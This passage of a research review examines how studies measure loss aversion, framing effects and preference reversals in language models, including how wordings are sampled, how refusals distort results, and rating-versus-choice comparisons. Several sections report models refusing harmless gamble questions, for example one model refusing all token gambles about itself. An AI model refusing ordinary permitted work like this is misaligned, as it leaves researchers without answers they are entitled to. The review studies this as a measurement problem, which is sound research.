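Here σ is the logistic function used earlier for acceptance, θ is the leaning that the dilemma itself produces, and m is the effect of the wording, which adds to θ in one version of the question and subtracts in the other. A smaller scale s makes the answers more decisive.

The formula can be used to combine the results from two versions of a question about a gamble. Suppose a model takes the sure amount 90% of the time in one version and 50% in the other. The corresponding values of (θ ± m)/s are 2.2 and 0. Their midpoint gives θ/s = 1.1, and half their difference gives m/s = 1.1. Without the effect of the wording, the model would take the sure amount 75% of the time, slightly more than the plain average of 70%. In this example the wording matters as much as the choice itself, which a researcher could not have learned from one version alone.

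No standard correction for a bias towards "no" would work, because some models lean towards "yes". In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about legal, financial and medical cases, using plain and negated questions such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?". Most models were more accurate when the right answer was "yes", which suggests they lean towards agreement. The models averaged between 52% and 61% correct on yes/no questions, but none answered every version of a question correctly for even one case. That standard is severe, because each case came in more than 54 versions, some of which drew attention to misleading evidence. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

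### Twenty models and 360 people

Reasoning made a large difference in an experiment by Ge and colleagues, which varied several of these features together and tested people on the same gambles. The experiment used three pairs of gambles: a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96; an 80% chance of $5,000 or $3,500 for certain; and a 10% chance of $7 or a 20% chance of $4. Each pair appeared as gains and as losses, and in two orders. The prompt gave either the odds or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. It asked for a letter alone, a letter with one sentence of explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. These variations made 324 questions, and each of the 20 models answered every question ten times.

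The seven commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of an imaginary respondent who always takes the option with the higher expected value. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices correlated only 0.14 with expected value, probably because Ge and colleagues had selected gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the higher expected value.

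Reversing the order of the options or switching between gains and losses often changed the conversational models' choices but hardly affected the reasoning models. People were much closer to the reasoning models in both respects. A large framing effect in a conversational model is therefore not evidence that it chooses as people do, at least on these gambles.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation changed choices too, bringing most models closer to expected value but moving Claude Haiku 4.5 further away. Asking for mathematics often undid part of the gain. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models, which lack training in mathematical reasoning, may write more without choosing better. The order of the reply could also matter. The prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, and if a model writes the letter first, the request for an explanation can influence the choice but the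 explanation itself can't. Ge and colleagues did not test whether giving reasons before the choice would have a different effect.

Asking a model for reasons does not reliably reduce order effects. In Brucks and Toubia's experiments, it lowered GPT-4's rate of picking the first option from 67.9% to 58.3% but strengthened GPT-3's preference for that option. It is still unclear whether models react to such requests more than people do, because Ge and colleagues' participants did not receive every type of request.

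When payoff histories replaced the stated odds, the choices of all seven commercial models moved away from expected value and towards the human pattern, whereas people's choices moved towards expected value. The conversational models shifted by far the most. Part of the models' shift may be due to luck in the histories. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning pays nothing in 20 draws about 12% of the time, and avoiding the gamble would be a reasonable response to that history. Consistent with this, many of the models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20.

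Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for general claims about how models choose. A preference for the first option shows most when the options are nearly equal, as in the first pair, where the expected values are $33.00 and $32.64. Other gambles could produce larger or smaller order effects in the same models. Ge and colleagues report that the division into two groups is highly significant (p < 0.001), but they tested this by simulating repeated answers to the same questions. Their result shows that the groups would probably reappear if the models answered those questions again, but it doesn't establish whether they would reappear with other gambles.

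Ge and colleagues also tested eight of the models with three prompt openings, changing "You will be provided with" to "Here are" or "Please consider". The two groups remained distinct. This is mildly reassuring, but they did not change the description of the gambles.

### Odds in words

Outside experiments, people more often say that something is "likely" than that it has a 70% chance. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference in wording affects λ. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared utility functions in six small models.) The 2025 study used five open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and instructed them not to reason, because nearly all models calculate the expected value when allowed to reason.

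The team first estimated the numerical probability that each model treated as equivalent to each expression. They had the models choose between a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and a win described only as "likely", and looked for the stated chance at which a model chose each option half the time. This was 65% for Qwen2.5 32B and just under 5% for Qwen2.5 7B. People usually take "likely" to mean about 80%.

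The smaller model's figure can't reflect only how it understands the word, since the same method gave 20% for "unlikely". The option with a numerical chance was always labeled K, and the one with a verbal chance was always labeled U. If a model preferred K, or preferred exact numbers, the method would underestimate the probability it assigns to every verbal expression.

Next, the team fitted λ to 256 answers for each of 35 lotteries, seven of which involved both gains and losses. They then replaced the percentages with expressions that had roughly the same value for the model being tested. If λ measured a stable attitude to losses, it should have stayed about the same.

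| Where words replaced percentages | λ for Qwen2.5 32B | Fit acceptable by the team's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.21 | yes |
| Safer option, lotteries without losses | 1.34 | yes |
| Safer option, all lotteries | 0.95 | yes |
| Riskier option, all lotteries | 2.01 | no |
| Both options, all lotteries | 1.82 | no |

The two highest values come from fits that the team's own criteria would reject, so the apparent jump to 2.01 is weak evidence. The other three values still fall on both sides of 1. The model would seem mildly loss averse from the second row alone and neutral from the third. Mistral 7B's values varied even more, from 0.01, the lowest the fit allowed, to 2.26.

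Wang, Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the lotteries but always labeled the safer option K, so a preference for the letter K would look like caution. We therefore can't tell how much of any of these values reflects the gambles rather than the label.

### Treating wording as a sample

A researcher can test both answer orders and both assignments of letters to the options, but can't test every way of describing a coin toss. The wordings in a study are therefore a sample, like the participants in a human experiment, and a study with one prompt has a sample of one wording.

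Making more calls with that prompt doesn't help. Suppose acceptance rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of τ. If a researcher uses W wordings and draws n answers from each, the typical error of the average acceptance rate is the square root of:

τ²/W + v/(W × n)

The second term comes from repeated draws, where v is the average variance of single answers to the same wording. It shrinks with every additional call. The first term shrinks only when the researcher adds wordings. For an average acceptance rate of 50% and a τ of 15 percentage points, v is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, and a budget of 1,000 calls gives very different results depending on how the researcher spends it:

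| Wordings | Answers to each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

A researcher who used one wording and estimated the error only from repeated draws would report 1.5 points, a tenth of the real error. The underestimate is even greater at temperature 0, where only a new wording can add information.

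Collecting one answer to each of 1,000 wordings gives the most precise average, but measuring how much wordings differ requires several answers to each. Even if all wordings had the same true acceptance rate, their observed rates would differ by chance, so the researcher has to subtract this chance variation to estimate τ. With 50 wordings and 20 answers each, chance alone would spread the observed rates by about 11 percentage points.

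*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the variance in answers from 12 models that each answered 10 creativity prompts 100 times. Differences between prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality but only 4.2% of the variance in the quantity of output, where repeated draws from the same model explained 33.7%. The 4.2% matters more when answers are averaged, because averaging 100 answers to one prompt reduces the contribution from repeated draws from 33.7 to about 0.3 on the same scale and leaves the 4.2 unchanged. The percentages do show that the effect of the prompt depends on what the researcher measures. But these prompts weren't paraphrases of a single task, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how much wording matters for gambles.

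In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh vary other choices alongside the wording for models that stand in for survey respondents. They list the prompts a researcher could reasonably defend, varying features such as persona, framing, temperature and number of examples, and calculate how much of the variance in the answers each feature explains. This shows whether a finding holds across most of these prompts or only in the one a researcher happened to choose.

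A new wording can change the model's fixed leaning toward accepting or rejecting gambles, its loss-aversion coefficient λ, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone. They have to present the full range of gains and losses in each wording and estimate the two separately. If λ averages 1.3 but ranges from 0.8 to 1.8 across wordings, a study can't report a single coefficient for the model without specifying the prompt.

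The paraphrases also have to offer the same choice. "Would you play?" and "Choose between the toss and $0" have the same payoffs, but Ert and Erev's students answered them differently, so the two belong in separate conditions, each with its own set of paraphrases. Model-written paraphrases may be too similar to one another, which would make τ look smaller than it is.

Testing a sample of wordings isn't always necessary. If a company plans to have a model screen investments with one fixed prompt, the right test is to sample a thousand answers to that prompt. Those answers would be little help in predicting how the model treats losses when customers describe their investments in their own words.

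## Refusals and declined gambles

Changing the wording can also affect whether a model answers at all. A program that scans replies for "accept" and "reject" can easily miscount a refusal to take part in the test as a rejection of the gamble.

### Five kinds of output

For a toss that wins $15 or loses $10, the replies that don't accept it fall into five groups:

| Output | Example | Evidence about the gamble |
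|---|---|---|
| Declines the task | "I can't help with gambling decisions." | none |
| Disclaims any stake | "As an AI, I have no money or preferences." | none |
| Advises without choosing | "It depends on whether you can afford to lose $10." | none that fixes a choice |
| Unreadable | a reply that breaks off before the answer | unknown, since it may contain a choice |
| Rejects the gamble | "I would turn it down." | a choice, for whatever reason |

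A reply can belong to more than one group. For example, "I have no money, but I would accept" contains both a disclaimer and an acceptance, and the researcher should count it as an acceptance.

Even when a model clearly rejects a gamble, the reason may be a rule against encouraging gambling rather than loss aversion. To check for this, researchers can scatter a few coin tosses that could win $1,000 or lose $1 through the list, since a model following such a rule would reject those too.

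Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, sorted replies in a similar way before scoring them. He asked eight models about outcomes such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five methods. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3% of the time, refused 18.4% of the questions, and answered another 14.7% in a form the program couldn't read. Hermes 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, gave usable answers only 37.1% of the time, but it refused just 1.3% of the questions. Most of its failures were malformed replies, and about a third of its replies hit the length limit. Counting every unusable reply as a refusal would have ranked Hermes as the most reluctant of the eight.

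These questions involved no gambles, but they show how much refusal depends on the method. Across the models, 92.3% of answers were usable when the question described the intensity of an outcome in words, compared with 71.9% when the models had to give an exchange rate between outcomes. All eight models had passed a 50-question screen for refusals, but passing only required engaging with half of the questions, so such a screen is a poor guide to how many answers the main test will lose.

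### What happens when a study drops refusals

Suppose a researcher offers the toss 100 times. The model refuses to answer 30 times, rejects the toss 42 times and accepts it 28 times. If the researcher drops the refusals, the rejection rate is 42/70 = 60%. But if all 30 refused calls would otherwise have accepted, the rate would be 42%, and if they would all have rejected, it would be 72%. In general, if a share r of the calls end in refusal and a share q of the rest reject the gamble, the rejection rate lies between:

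(1 − r)q and (1 − r)q + r

The range is as wide as the refusal rate, however many calls the researcher makes. Every way of turning the refusals into a single figure depends on an assumption about what the model would have chosen:

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Rejection rate | Assumption about the refused calls |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60% | they would have split like the other 70 |
| Code them as midway | 57% | they would have split evenly |
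| Count them as rejections | 72% | they would all have rejected |
| Count them as acceptances | 42% | they would all have accepted |

Since 42% and 72% lie on either side of one half, the data don't show whether the model would usually take this toss.

Refusals distort results more when a study compares two versions of a task with different refusal rates. If both versions lose the same number and kind of answers, the errors tend to cancel. But suppose a model would choose the sure option 60 times out of 100 whether the text is about gains or losses. It answers every question about gains, but the word "lose" triggers 30 refusals, all in calls where it would otherwise have chosen the sure option. That leaves 30 sure choices among 70 answers, or 43%, compared with 60% for gains. The study would report a 17-point framing effect in the same direction as in humans, even though the framing did not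 change the model's preference.

The same process can hide loss aversion. Suppose a model rejects a toss that wins $6 or loses $4 in 40 of 100 calls, and would reject a toss that wins $6 or loses $5 in 60 of 100. If 30 of those 60 rejections become refusals, only 30 of the remaining 70 answers are rejections. The model then appears to accept the second toss more often than not, which implies a λ below 1.2. Without the refusals, the estimate would have been between 1.2 and 1.5.

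*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes a related point about tests of social bias. If researchers filter out refusals before scoring, they miss any difference in how often a model refuses different groups, at any refusal rate above zero.

### How studies have handled missing answers

Bose found the clearest case of uneven refusal in a classic experiment on favouritism. The model, gpt-oss-120B, belonged to one of two arbitrary groups and had to divide points between them. In the textbook version, one group prefers paintings by Klee and the other prefers Kandinsky. When the prompt named the experiment and gave no persona, the model refused 23.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one.

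Naming the experiment raised refusals for the painting groups from 14.4% to 23.8%, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when a coin flip had assigned people to groups with nonsense names. Bose suggests that in the second case the label made it clear that the exercise was harmless. The conditions being compared therefore lost different shares of their answers. In the named textbook version, the model's remaining answers favoured its own group by between 0.21 and 0.25 of the points, both without a persona and with the agreeable one. A model that objects to favouring a group would plausibly have split the points evenly in the calls it refused. Counting those calls as even splits would lower a score of 0.22 without a persona to about 0.17.

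At first these refusals were missing from the results. The model wrote its apologies with curly apostrophes, but the program's list of refusal phrases contained only straight ones, so the program recorded the refusals as parsing errors. Researchers who rely on such a list should read a sample of the replies it doesn't flag. *Refusal Is Not Scored* made a more limited check, searching its unflagged replies for other refusal wordings, and found none.

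Refusals can also remove a whole model from a study. Payne left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to make the decisions in his military scenarios, and tested the older Gemini 1.5 Pro instead. His results therefore describe only models that answered. Hung's main analysis likewise excludes three of his eight models, Claude, Hermes and Llama.

Payne also excluded the 2.3% of replies that his program couldn't parse, although he notes that many of them contained a readable decision. In the four geopolitical scenarios, this removed 32 of 500 answers to the gain versions but only 3 of 500 to the loss versions. The trade-route scenario lost 13 of 125 answers in its gain version and none in its loss version. In the remaining answers to that scenario, the models took the safe option 82.1% of the time for gains and 88.0% for losses. If the 13 missing answers were included, the figure for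 gains could be anywhere from 73.6% to 84.0%. That is still below 88.0%, so the exclusions didn't create the difference, though they leave its size uncertain.

Yechiam and Tarabeih kept the missing answers in their second study, where GPT-4o chose neither option in 3.5% of cases. They coded the sure amount as 1, the lottery as 0 and a missing answer as 0.5. This coding can't shift an overall average by more than 1.75 percentage points, and the findings held when they removed the missing answers. But it treats the model as indifferent between the options, and a model that declines to choose may not be.

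Qwen often wrote at length without reaching a decision, so Yechiam and Tarabeih told it to give only a final answer. This solved the missing data problem but gave the two models different instructions. Asking a model for an explanation can change its choice, so part of any difference between GPT-4o and Qwen could come from the difference in instructions.

Reasoning models can fail to choose for other reasons. Wang and colleagues report that some models described several scenarios and gave a recommendation for each, while others got stuck in their reasoning and never reached a final answer. The researchers present these observations as preliminary and don't say how often either problem occurred.

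### Refusals in gambles for money

There is very little published evidence on how often models refuse mixed gambles. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used gain-only, loss-only and mixed gambles, and excluded non-numeric or ambiguous answers, which made up less than 2% of the total. This low rate is reassuring only if the exclusions were spread evenly across the three types. About one in eight items were mixed gambles, so if all the excluded answers came from them, up to about a sixth of the mixed-gamble answers could have been excluded.

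The most detailed figures for a 2026 model come from gambles in which nothing can be lost. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. Some gambles were for dollars and others for tokens, an invented currency with no use outside the test. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers excluded it from their main analysis. In gambles with no story, it refused up to 33% of the calls for a single item. It refused every time when the tokens were for the model itself, and 69% of the time when they were for a person.

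On the same prompts, the earlier Claude Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of its 18,150. A test that worked on one model therefore may not get answers from its successor.

Mikaelson and colleagues' own data count against their use of Opus 5.5's refusals as evidence that it shows more extreme risk aversion than Opus 5. A risk-averse model could take the sure amount, which was always available, instead of refusing. Neither the average payoff nor the spread of the outcomes explained the refusals. In a story about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect a reaction to the wording, but they couldn't investigate because the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason.

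### Remedies and their faults

The most common remedy is to force a choice. Bini and colleagues offered a bet to win $110 or lose $100, and the prompt allowed only "Accept" or "Turn down". Forcing a choice seems to reduce refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models on tasks such as judging whether a text is offensive, and they tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't require an answer. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the time under the loosest prompt.

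But a forced choice doesn't show what the model would have chosen if it had been willing to answer. "Turn down" is the closest available answer to "I'd rather not take part", so many of the refusals are probably recorded as rejections. In the example of the 100 calls, forcing a choice could raise the rejection rate to 72%, and nothing in the data would show that 30 of those rejections had been refusals.

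A forced choice also hides indifference. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that they couldn't be "neutral", although neutral is the right answer to an even bet for a respondent with λ = 1. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Ge and colleagues, added the options "Equal" and "Depends". It excluded these answers from its rankings and reported their frequency separately. For gambles, "Equal" would mark the point where the model switches between accepting and rejecting, but a cautious model might choose "Depends" for everything.

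Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can skip the written reply and compare the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" as the first word. Suppose the model puts 6% on "reject", 2% on "accept" and 92% on "I", the first word of "I can't help with that". Rejection then gets 75% of the combined probability of the two answers. This figure ignores the 92% on "I", so the method excludes refusals just as deleting them from the written replies would. The method also works poorly for reasoning models, because their choice depends on reasoning they haven't yet written.

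Rewording the gamble as advice for someone else avoids the objection that an AI has no money. But it lowered Opus 5.5's refusals on the token gambles only from 100% to 69%, and it can change the preference being measured. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for themselves and for a person, whose preference they had to estimate. Some models were more cautious when choosing for the person, even though no loss was possible. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at about 9.6 tokens for itself and 7.8 for a person. Opus 5 switched at 9.1 and 8.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction.

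A neutral story can remove the association with gambling. One story uses tokens, which are close to a neutral resource, and another offers a choice between a traditional crop and a drought-resistant one with uncertain yields. But none of these tests has a mixed version, with both possible gains and possible losses, and Opus 5.5 still refused a third of the calls in stories about human affairs.

Framing a gamble as a story can also introduce reasons specific to that story. In one, a pension fund for retired teachers can earn a fixed 6% a year or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return but chose the fixed return, citing its duty to the teachers and the difficulty of recovering from a shortfall. "Losses in this context are stickier than gains," it wrote. The model attributed this asymmetry between gains and losses to how pension funds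 work, and might not apply it to a story about crops.

Reporting bounds avoids guessing what the refused calls would have chosen, but the bounds can be too wide to use. For Opus 5.5's choices about its own tokens, they run from 0% to 100%. We can narrow the bounds by assuming that the refused calls would have rejected the toss at least as often as the answered ones did, which shrinks the range in the example from 42–72% to 60–72%. This assumption is reasonable if the refusals come from caution about risk, but Opus 5.5's sensitivity to the order of the options shows that they may not.

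Bounds also treat a refusal as a hidden choice, which matters more for estimating λ than for predicting what a deployed model will do. If a trading agent refuses to respond to a gamble whose alternative is zero, the result is the same as rejecting the gamble. If the alternative is a sure $5, an agent that refuses also misses out on the $5.

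## Whether choices, ratings and prices agree

Even if a model's choices about gambles imply the same λ under every wording, that estimate comes from a single method. Convergent validity requires it to agree with other measures, such as ratings and prices. For example, a model that weighs losses more heavily than gains should rate losing £5 as more intense than winning £5. The methods use different units, so they may differ on the size of the asymmetry but should agree on its direction.

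### Rating one outcome at a time

The nine assistant models that Marks and Vollberg tested chose between gambles and sure amounts, and also rated outcomes. In the rating task, a model read that it would pick one of two shapes at random, winning an amount such as £5 if it picked the correct shape and nothing otherwise. It then rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). In a matching question, it rated how it would feel if it lost £5. The amounts ran from £0.20 to £12, and each question was sent in a separate call so the model couldn't compare its answers. The gambles in the choice task were all 50/50 and covered the same range of amounts.

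They summarised the ratings with a curve similar to the prospect-theory value function:

rating of an outcome of £x = s × x^ρ

Here the scale s is the fitted rating of a £1 outcome, and ρ sets how quickly ratings grow with the amount. Both are fitted separately for gains and losses. Every ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the 0.88 estimated from human choices, so the ratings responded only weakly to the amount. For example, GPT-5 nano's fitted rating for winning £10 was about 1.4 times its fitted rating for winning £1.

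Dividing the loss scale by the gain scale gives a figure that we can compare with λ, since both are above 1 when losses weigh more:

| Model | Rating scale, gains | Rating scale, losses | Losses ÷ gains | λ in mixed gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | 8.0 | 0.32 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 13.4 | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.9 | 29.8 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 17.2 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
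| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 nano | 26.7 | 23.0 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

Eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, which is the reverse of loss aversion. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only above about £2. A base model that Marks and Vollberg had tested earlier also favoured gains. The limited response range may partly explain why ratings rise so little with the amount, because a model that gives 40 for winning 20p has little room left for £12. But the range is symmetric, so it doesn't explain why gains score higher.

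The models' choices did not match these ratings. Gemini 3 Flash's fitted ratings are about 38 for winning £1 and −32 for losing £12, so if it had chosen by its ratings, it would have accepted a gamble with an even chance of each. But it took only 5.6% of the gambles with a lower expected value than the sure option.

The λ values estimated from choices ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, but the lowest and highest values came from the two models whose choices the formulas fit worst. For Llama 4 Maverick, which had the λ of 1.59, the fit was worse than predicting its average rate of gambling every time. The other seven values were between 1.03 and 1.19, and even these may not mean that the models weighted losses more heavily than gains. Eight of the nine models usually took the sure option when it had the same expected value as the gamble, and breaking ties this way pushes λ slightly above 1.

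People's ratings and choices differ too. Marks and Vollberg adapted their task from a human study in which participants rated gains and losses about equally, although people's choices over larger stakes usually show loss aversion. The models are unusual in that their ratings clearly favour gains.

### Rating outcomes together

Two of the models also gave ratings in conditions that let them compare outcomes. In one, each prompt contained the model's earlier questions and answers. In the other, all the outcomes appeared in a single list. The choice task changed in the same way, and here λ comes from a fit to all the gambles, including those with only gains or only losses:

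| Model | Condition | ρ (gains, losses) | Losses ÷ gains at £1 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One at a time | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier answers shown | 0.56, 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All in one list | 0.96, 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 nano | One at a time | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier answers shown | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 nano | All in one list | 0.98, 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

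When the models rated all outcomes in one list, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always involves a comparison, so ratings made in isolation may be the wrong ones to check choices against. On this view, ratings and choices largely agree when both allow comparison.

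Kimi K2.5 fits this account well. As comparison became easier, its rating ratio and its λ rose together, and both ended at 1.14. But this is only one model in three conditions, and 1.14 is not reliably different from 1. The fitted λ also partly reflects how decisively the model chose between two losses. GPT-5 nano did not show the same pattern, and its rating ratio was lowest in the condition where its λ was highest.

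GPT-5 nano may also have produced symmetric ratings by simply copying the amounts. In 25 of its 30 simulated runs, it rated every outcome at face value, giving 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, which they may be, but a program that copied the numbers would produce them too. If the same model then chooses by expected value, the agreement between its ratings and its choices shows only that it handles numbers the same way in both tasks.

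A second version of the study described the outcomes as percentage moves in share prices. Both models again favoured gains when they judged outcomes in isolation, and the asymmetry disappeared when they could compare outcomes. In five of the six conditions, the models' choices followed expected value so closely that the data couldn't determine λ. In the sixth, the estimate of λ was 1.007.

Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's own ratings predict its choices better than money does. They replaced the money values in the choice formula with each run's fitted rating curve and compared the two versions on BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The most informative condition let the model see its earlier ratings as it chose. For GPT-5 nano, money did much better, with a BIC of 650 against 1,534 for ratings. For Kimi K2.5, ratings did better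 at first, with 985 against 1,393 for money. However, each run had its own rating curve, while a single money formula had to fit all 30 runs. When each run also had its own money formula, money did better, with a BIC of 819.

This comparison tests the shape of the ratings more than their asymmetry. The rating-based formula had separate free weights for gains and losses, so it could cancel out a preference for gains. Its failure suggests that the sharp flattening of the ratings doesn't carry over to choices, but a model could still have an asymmetry that affects both ratings and choices.

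### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Prices are a third way to elicit a preference. Someone who values a 50% chance of $30 at $12 should prefer a certain $14 to that gamble, but people often break this rule. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the earliest comparisons of choices and prices to Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), whose work Grether and Plott (1979) later popularised among economists. In a typical experiment, people see one gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large one, such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40. Many choose the first but put a higher price on the second, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

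A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. It used 28 such pairs, plus eight in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the models answered three questions in separate calls: which gamble they preferred, what they would sell the safer one for, and what they would sell the riskier one for. Each question ran ten times in every combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings (lowest and highest), for a total of 25,920 calls across the four models.

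Since no call contained both a choice and a price, the experiment had to compare rates. Let c be the share of calls that choose the safer gamble, and q the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer gamble exceeds one for the riskier gamble, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency is:

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble with probability c = 0.8 and prices it higher than the riskier one with probability q = 0.35. If we pair choices and prices from separate calls at random, they disagree in c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q = 0.52 + 0.07 = 59% of pairs. The first term is the pattern seen in humans, who choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher, and the second term is the opposite pattern. Some of this disagreement could come from pairing unrelated calls, but at least |c − q| = 45% of pairs must disagree however we match choices with prices.

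| Main prompt format | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent overall | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum that any matching leaves | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The models made the human-like reversal about four times as often as the opposite one, whereas random answers would divide evenly between the two. Random answers would also leave a minimum of only about 16%, because c and q are each estimated from ten calls. The overall rate of 48.4% is not evidence of a pattern by itself, because random answers would give 50%. The models rarely erred when one gamble was plainly better, so they could generally compare gambles. More reasoning reduced the reversals in all four models without eliminating them.

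Research on people suggests that asking for a price draws attention to the prize, because both are in dollars, while a choice gives more weight to the chance of winning. This could explain the result, but the models may also have recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its result. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also doesn't show that a model reverses its preference within a single conversation, as the original participants did within one session. The experimenter calls the paper a work in progress.

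The experiment affects how we should interpret the gap between ratings and choices, although it didn't estimate the loss-aversion coefficient, λ. People's choices and prices disagree in the same direction, and we don't usually conclude from this that people have no preferences. So disagreement between two methods doesn't distinguish a model from a person.

Selling and buying prices are more directly relevant to loss aversion, because giving up an object one owns is a loss. People typically ask more for an object than they would pay for it. *Sparks of Rationality* asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell ordinary items, such as a plain mug, and the highest price they would pay for the same items. For every model tested, the buying price was higher than the selling price. Qwen3-4B with reasoning gave an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89, although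 its λ in gambles was about 1.

The paper considers whether the models interpreted selling as a way to get rid of something. Qwen3-4B's selling price was $3.84 when the prompt said the owner wanted to get rid of the item, and $4.13 when the item was a gift that someone else wanted to buy. Both are far below the buying price, so this interpretation explains little of the gap between buying and selling prices. The paper suggests that models trained to be helpful quote a fair price instead of a self-interested one. If so, the selling price reflects how the model treats a customer, and the gap would be a poor measure of loss aversion even if the model were loss-averse.

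### Whether fear changes λ

Another test is whether λ responds to the same factors in models as in people. According to *Sparks of Rationality*, human experiments suggest that fear raises λ in mixed gambles even when the fear is unrelated to the gamble. The paper tried to reproduce this effect in models with 100 coin-toss gambles, which paired every whole-dollar gain from $5 to $14 with every whole-dollar loss in the same range. Its formula included a separate constant for a fixed tendency to answer "reject".

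The reasoning versions of Qwen3 had a neutral λ of about 1, which left plenty of room for an increase. Results from several models that answered without reasoning were unusable because their fits implied that larger losses made them more willing to gamble. These models had probably not followed the task.

One of the paper's two ways of inducing fear was to prompt the model to pretend to be a frightened person. Qwen3-4B then rejected nearly every toss. As with the overly strong personas, universal rejection puts no upper limit on λ. The paper still drew a line on its graph, using a λ 5% above the largest ratio of gain to loss that the model had rejected. If the model rejects every toss, that ratio is 14/5 and the line sits at 2.94. This value depends entirely on which gambles were in the set, even though it looks like strong human loss aversion.

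Where a fit was possible, the frightened prompt mainly raised the constant, which measures the fixed leaning, rather than the weight of losses. The model's written reasoning suggests this happened because it was applying a theory of how fear works, as requested. In one example, it wrote that the user wanted it to show fear, and inferred that a frightened person would avoid risk.

The other method changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers used texts labelled by emotion to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to fear. They added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model wrote its answer, without mentioning fear in the prompt. As they increased the multiple, Qwen3-4B's λ rose gradually from about 1 to about 1.5, as the human research predicts.

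This is the paper's best evidence that a model's λ can respond to something in a human-like way, but the change was not specific to losses. In gambles with no possible loss, the same steering lowered the exponent for gains from about 0.95 to 0.8 and made Qwen3-4B undervalue small and moderate chances of winning. General caution could therefore also explain the higher λ. By the earlier arithmetic, a respondent that disliked spread and deducted a fifth of it from a gamble's average would appear to have a λ of exactly 1.5.

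As a side effect, steering at high strengths made Qwen3-4B's choices depend less on expected value. In one example, the larger Qwen3-8B was given a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow under strong fear steering, and its response drifted from the question to which option was worse. The results also varied by model family, with the two methods trading off the constant and λ differently in Olmo 3 7B than in Qwen3.

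The paper tested prices under sadness and disgust but not fear, so we don't know whether the fear steering that raised λ would also raise selling prices relative to buying prices. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence than a change in λ alone.
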